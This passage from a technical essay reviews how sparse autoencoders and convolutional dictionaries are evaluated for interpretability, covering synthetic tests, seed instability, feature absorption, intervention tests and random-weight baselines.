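Synthetic activations are built from known directions, so the learned atoms can be checked against them. In the more realistic of the two synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The convolutional autoencoder tested on simulated neuron recordings similarly rebuilt the signal with the wrong waveforms.

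A test of long atoms needs at least two synthetic datasets. In the first, the true patterns would span several positions, and the dictionary should recover them after allowing for shifts. In the second, every true pattern would cover one position and occur independently of its neighbours, so any long atoms in the learned dictionary would be spurious.

A difference between two autoencoders is meaningful only if it is large relative to the variation between training runs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE trained with three random seeds had an FVE of 0.852 (standard deviation 0.001) and a score of 0.720 (standard deviation 0.049) for editing facts in the model. A gain of 0.01 in FVE would be clear, but a gain of 0.03 in editing could easily be due to chance. Barez and colleagues note that few comparisons of SAE types have rigorously accounted for this variation.

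A comparison this careful takes a lot of GPU time. Each of those SAEs, with 73,728 atoms and 500 million training tokens, took about 12 hours to train on one A100. Training SAEs at five sparsity levels with three seeds each would take about 7.5 days on the same GPU. If training time grows in proportion to the number of multiplications, the same set of runs with full atoms of extent eight would take about 60 days, not counting shuffled controls.

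### Testing atoms by intervention

The remaining control is to change the atoms and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, designed such tests using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They built a supervised dictionary from known attributes of the sentence (the two names and their order) and used it as a benchmark.

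One test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how well the model still does the task. Another keeps only the average activation and the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, to see whether the model fails without the rest. A third tests whether removing and adding a few features can change an attribute, such as a name. It measures the number of features changed and the size of the change, because replacing the whole vector would always work. The SAEs learned interpretable features for the task but were less effective for controlling the model than the supervised dictionary.

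Long atoms would also need a comparison between editing all of an atom's positions together and editing them one at a time, with the same total size of change. If the combined edit had a larger effect than the sum of the separate edits, this would be evidence that the network uses the pattern as a unit.

### Weak results on practical tasks

In 2025, several teams reported that SAEs did no better than simpler tools on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. SAE-based probes did better on some datasets, but combining them with ordinary probes did not consistently beat combining ordinary probes alone. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations, spotting poor-quality data and training probes on several tokens, but simple methods without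 SAEs achieved similar results.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early successes repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline, and that better reconstruction may not lead to better results on probing tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts that were absent from the training data. Linear probes did better, which is partly why the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

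The usual defence of SAEs is that they serve a different purpose from probes. A probe needs examples labelled with a known property, while an SAE can suggest properties that nobody thought to label. Barez and colleagues recommend considering supervised methods when the concept is known in advance, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. The defence is fair, but it needs evidence that SAEs have led to useful discoveries.

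Atoms that span several positions could help when the evidence for a property builds up over several tokens, but for a fair comparison the linear probe would need access to the same tokens. The results on multi-token probes suggest that a convolutional dictionary would then have the same problem as an SAE.

### Features that differ between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

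Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues later found, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), that much of this variation affects less important features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on one layer of GPT-2. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but most atoms had a match in nearly every SAE or in almost none. This threshold is loose, since directions up to 46° apart count as a match. The two studies also used different models and dictionary sizes, so the 75% here does not contradict the earlier 30%.

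The unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to make up for this, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable atoms and 11.3% of stable ones. They mentioned "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable atoms and 32.0% of stable ones.

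The unstable atoms rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Each SAE seems to learn a different set of axes for the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled atoms from several runs, removed duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained SAEs from that starting point. The resulting SAEs were more stable and explained nearly as much variance. But this further training made some atoms less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction.

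Longer atoms would probably worsen the instability, because of the shift ambiguity and because several short atoms can replace a long one. Comparing atoms at all shifts solves only the first problem. Suppose two atoms share the first half of a pattern exactly but have unrelated second halves of equal length. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so the rule would count them as a complete mismatch. Comparing the subspaces spanned by all the atoms and their shifts would be fairer. One hopeful sign is that descriptions of phrase properties are among the more reproducible ones, although position-wise SAEs already find these properties.

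### Absorption across positions

Feature absorption leaves gaps in an atom's activity. Barez and colleagues describe an atom for tokens that start with "S" that is inactive on "short" because a more specific atom for that word contains part of the same direction. Someone using the first atom as a detector would miss the word without warning. Researchers can look for such gaps by training a probe for the same property and checking where the probe responds but the atom does not.

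Sparsity favors absorption because one entry can replace two, as in the earlier example of a parent and a child. A long atom can remove this advantage when the parent lasts longer than the child. For example, a passage might have ten French tokens, one of them a place name, with "French" equally strong throughout.

| Dictionary | Entries with separate atoms | Entries if the child absorbs the parent |
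|---|---|---|
| Position-wise | 11 | 10 |
| Parent atom of extent ten | 2 | 3 |

Absorption shortens the position-wise code by removing the "French" entry at the place name. In the convolutional code, the parent would have to skip that token in the middle of its span, which takes two shorter atoms instead of one long one, so absorption makes the code longer. The convolutional code loses this advantage if the parent and child always cover the same positions.

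Long atoms can also cause a new kind of absorption. An atom for "New York" may replace the separate atoms for "New" and "York", so the atom for "New" is inactive whenever "York" follows. Hierarchical methods such as the Matryoshka SAE could be adapted to discourage this, but they would have to handle parts of a pattern as well as general and specific concepts.

### Plausible features without learning

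Heap and colleagues compared SAEs trained on normal Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on the same architectures with random weights. They used automated scores that measure how well a written description predicts where a feature is active. These scores were often similar, especially for the larger models, and so were the reconstruction measures in many cases. SAEs did much worse on a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

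One explanation is that text already consists of sparse, recurring parts, and a random network largely preserves them. An SAE can then find real regularities in the text that do not reflect what the model has learned. The effect is not universal. Bricken and colleagues found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and other researchers found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores are insufficient, not that SAEs fail.

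A simple measure of token variety did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most features still responded to only one or a few.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. A frozen decoder keeps its random atoms throughout training, and a frozen encoder keeps its random weights. In the soft-frozen version, each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where probing uses a single atom for each concept:

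| SAE | FVE | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well for automatic interpretability (0.88, compared with 0.90). But its atoms can still learn a great deal. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter test, and compared with it, training clearly improves reconstruction and editing but hardly improves probing. The paper describes its findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

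Convolutional dictionaries would inherit this problem and could make it harder to notice. A random network's activations still reflect that "New" often precedes "York", so a long atom could record the phrase and receive a convincing description. Such an atom is also active over more kinds of token than a single-token atom, so it would look more abstract on the measure that separated trained from random models. Calculating token variety separately for each offset within the atom would avoid this. For rank-one dictionaries, a further baseline with learned directions and frozen random profiles would show how much the learned profiles contribute.
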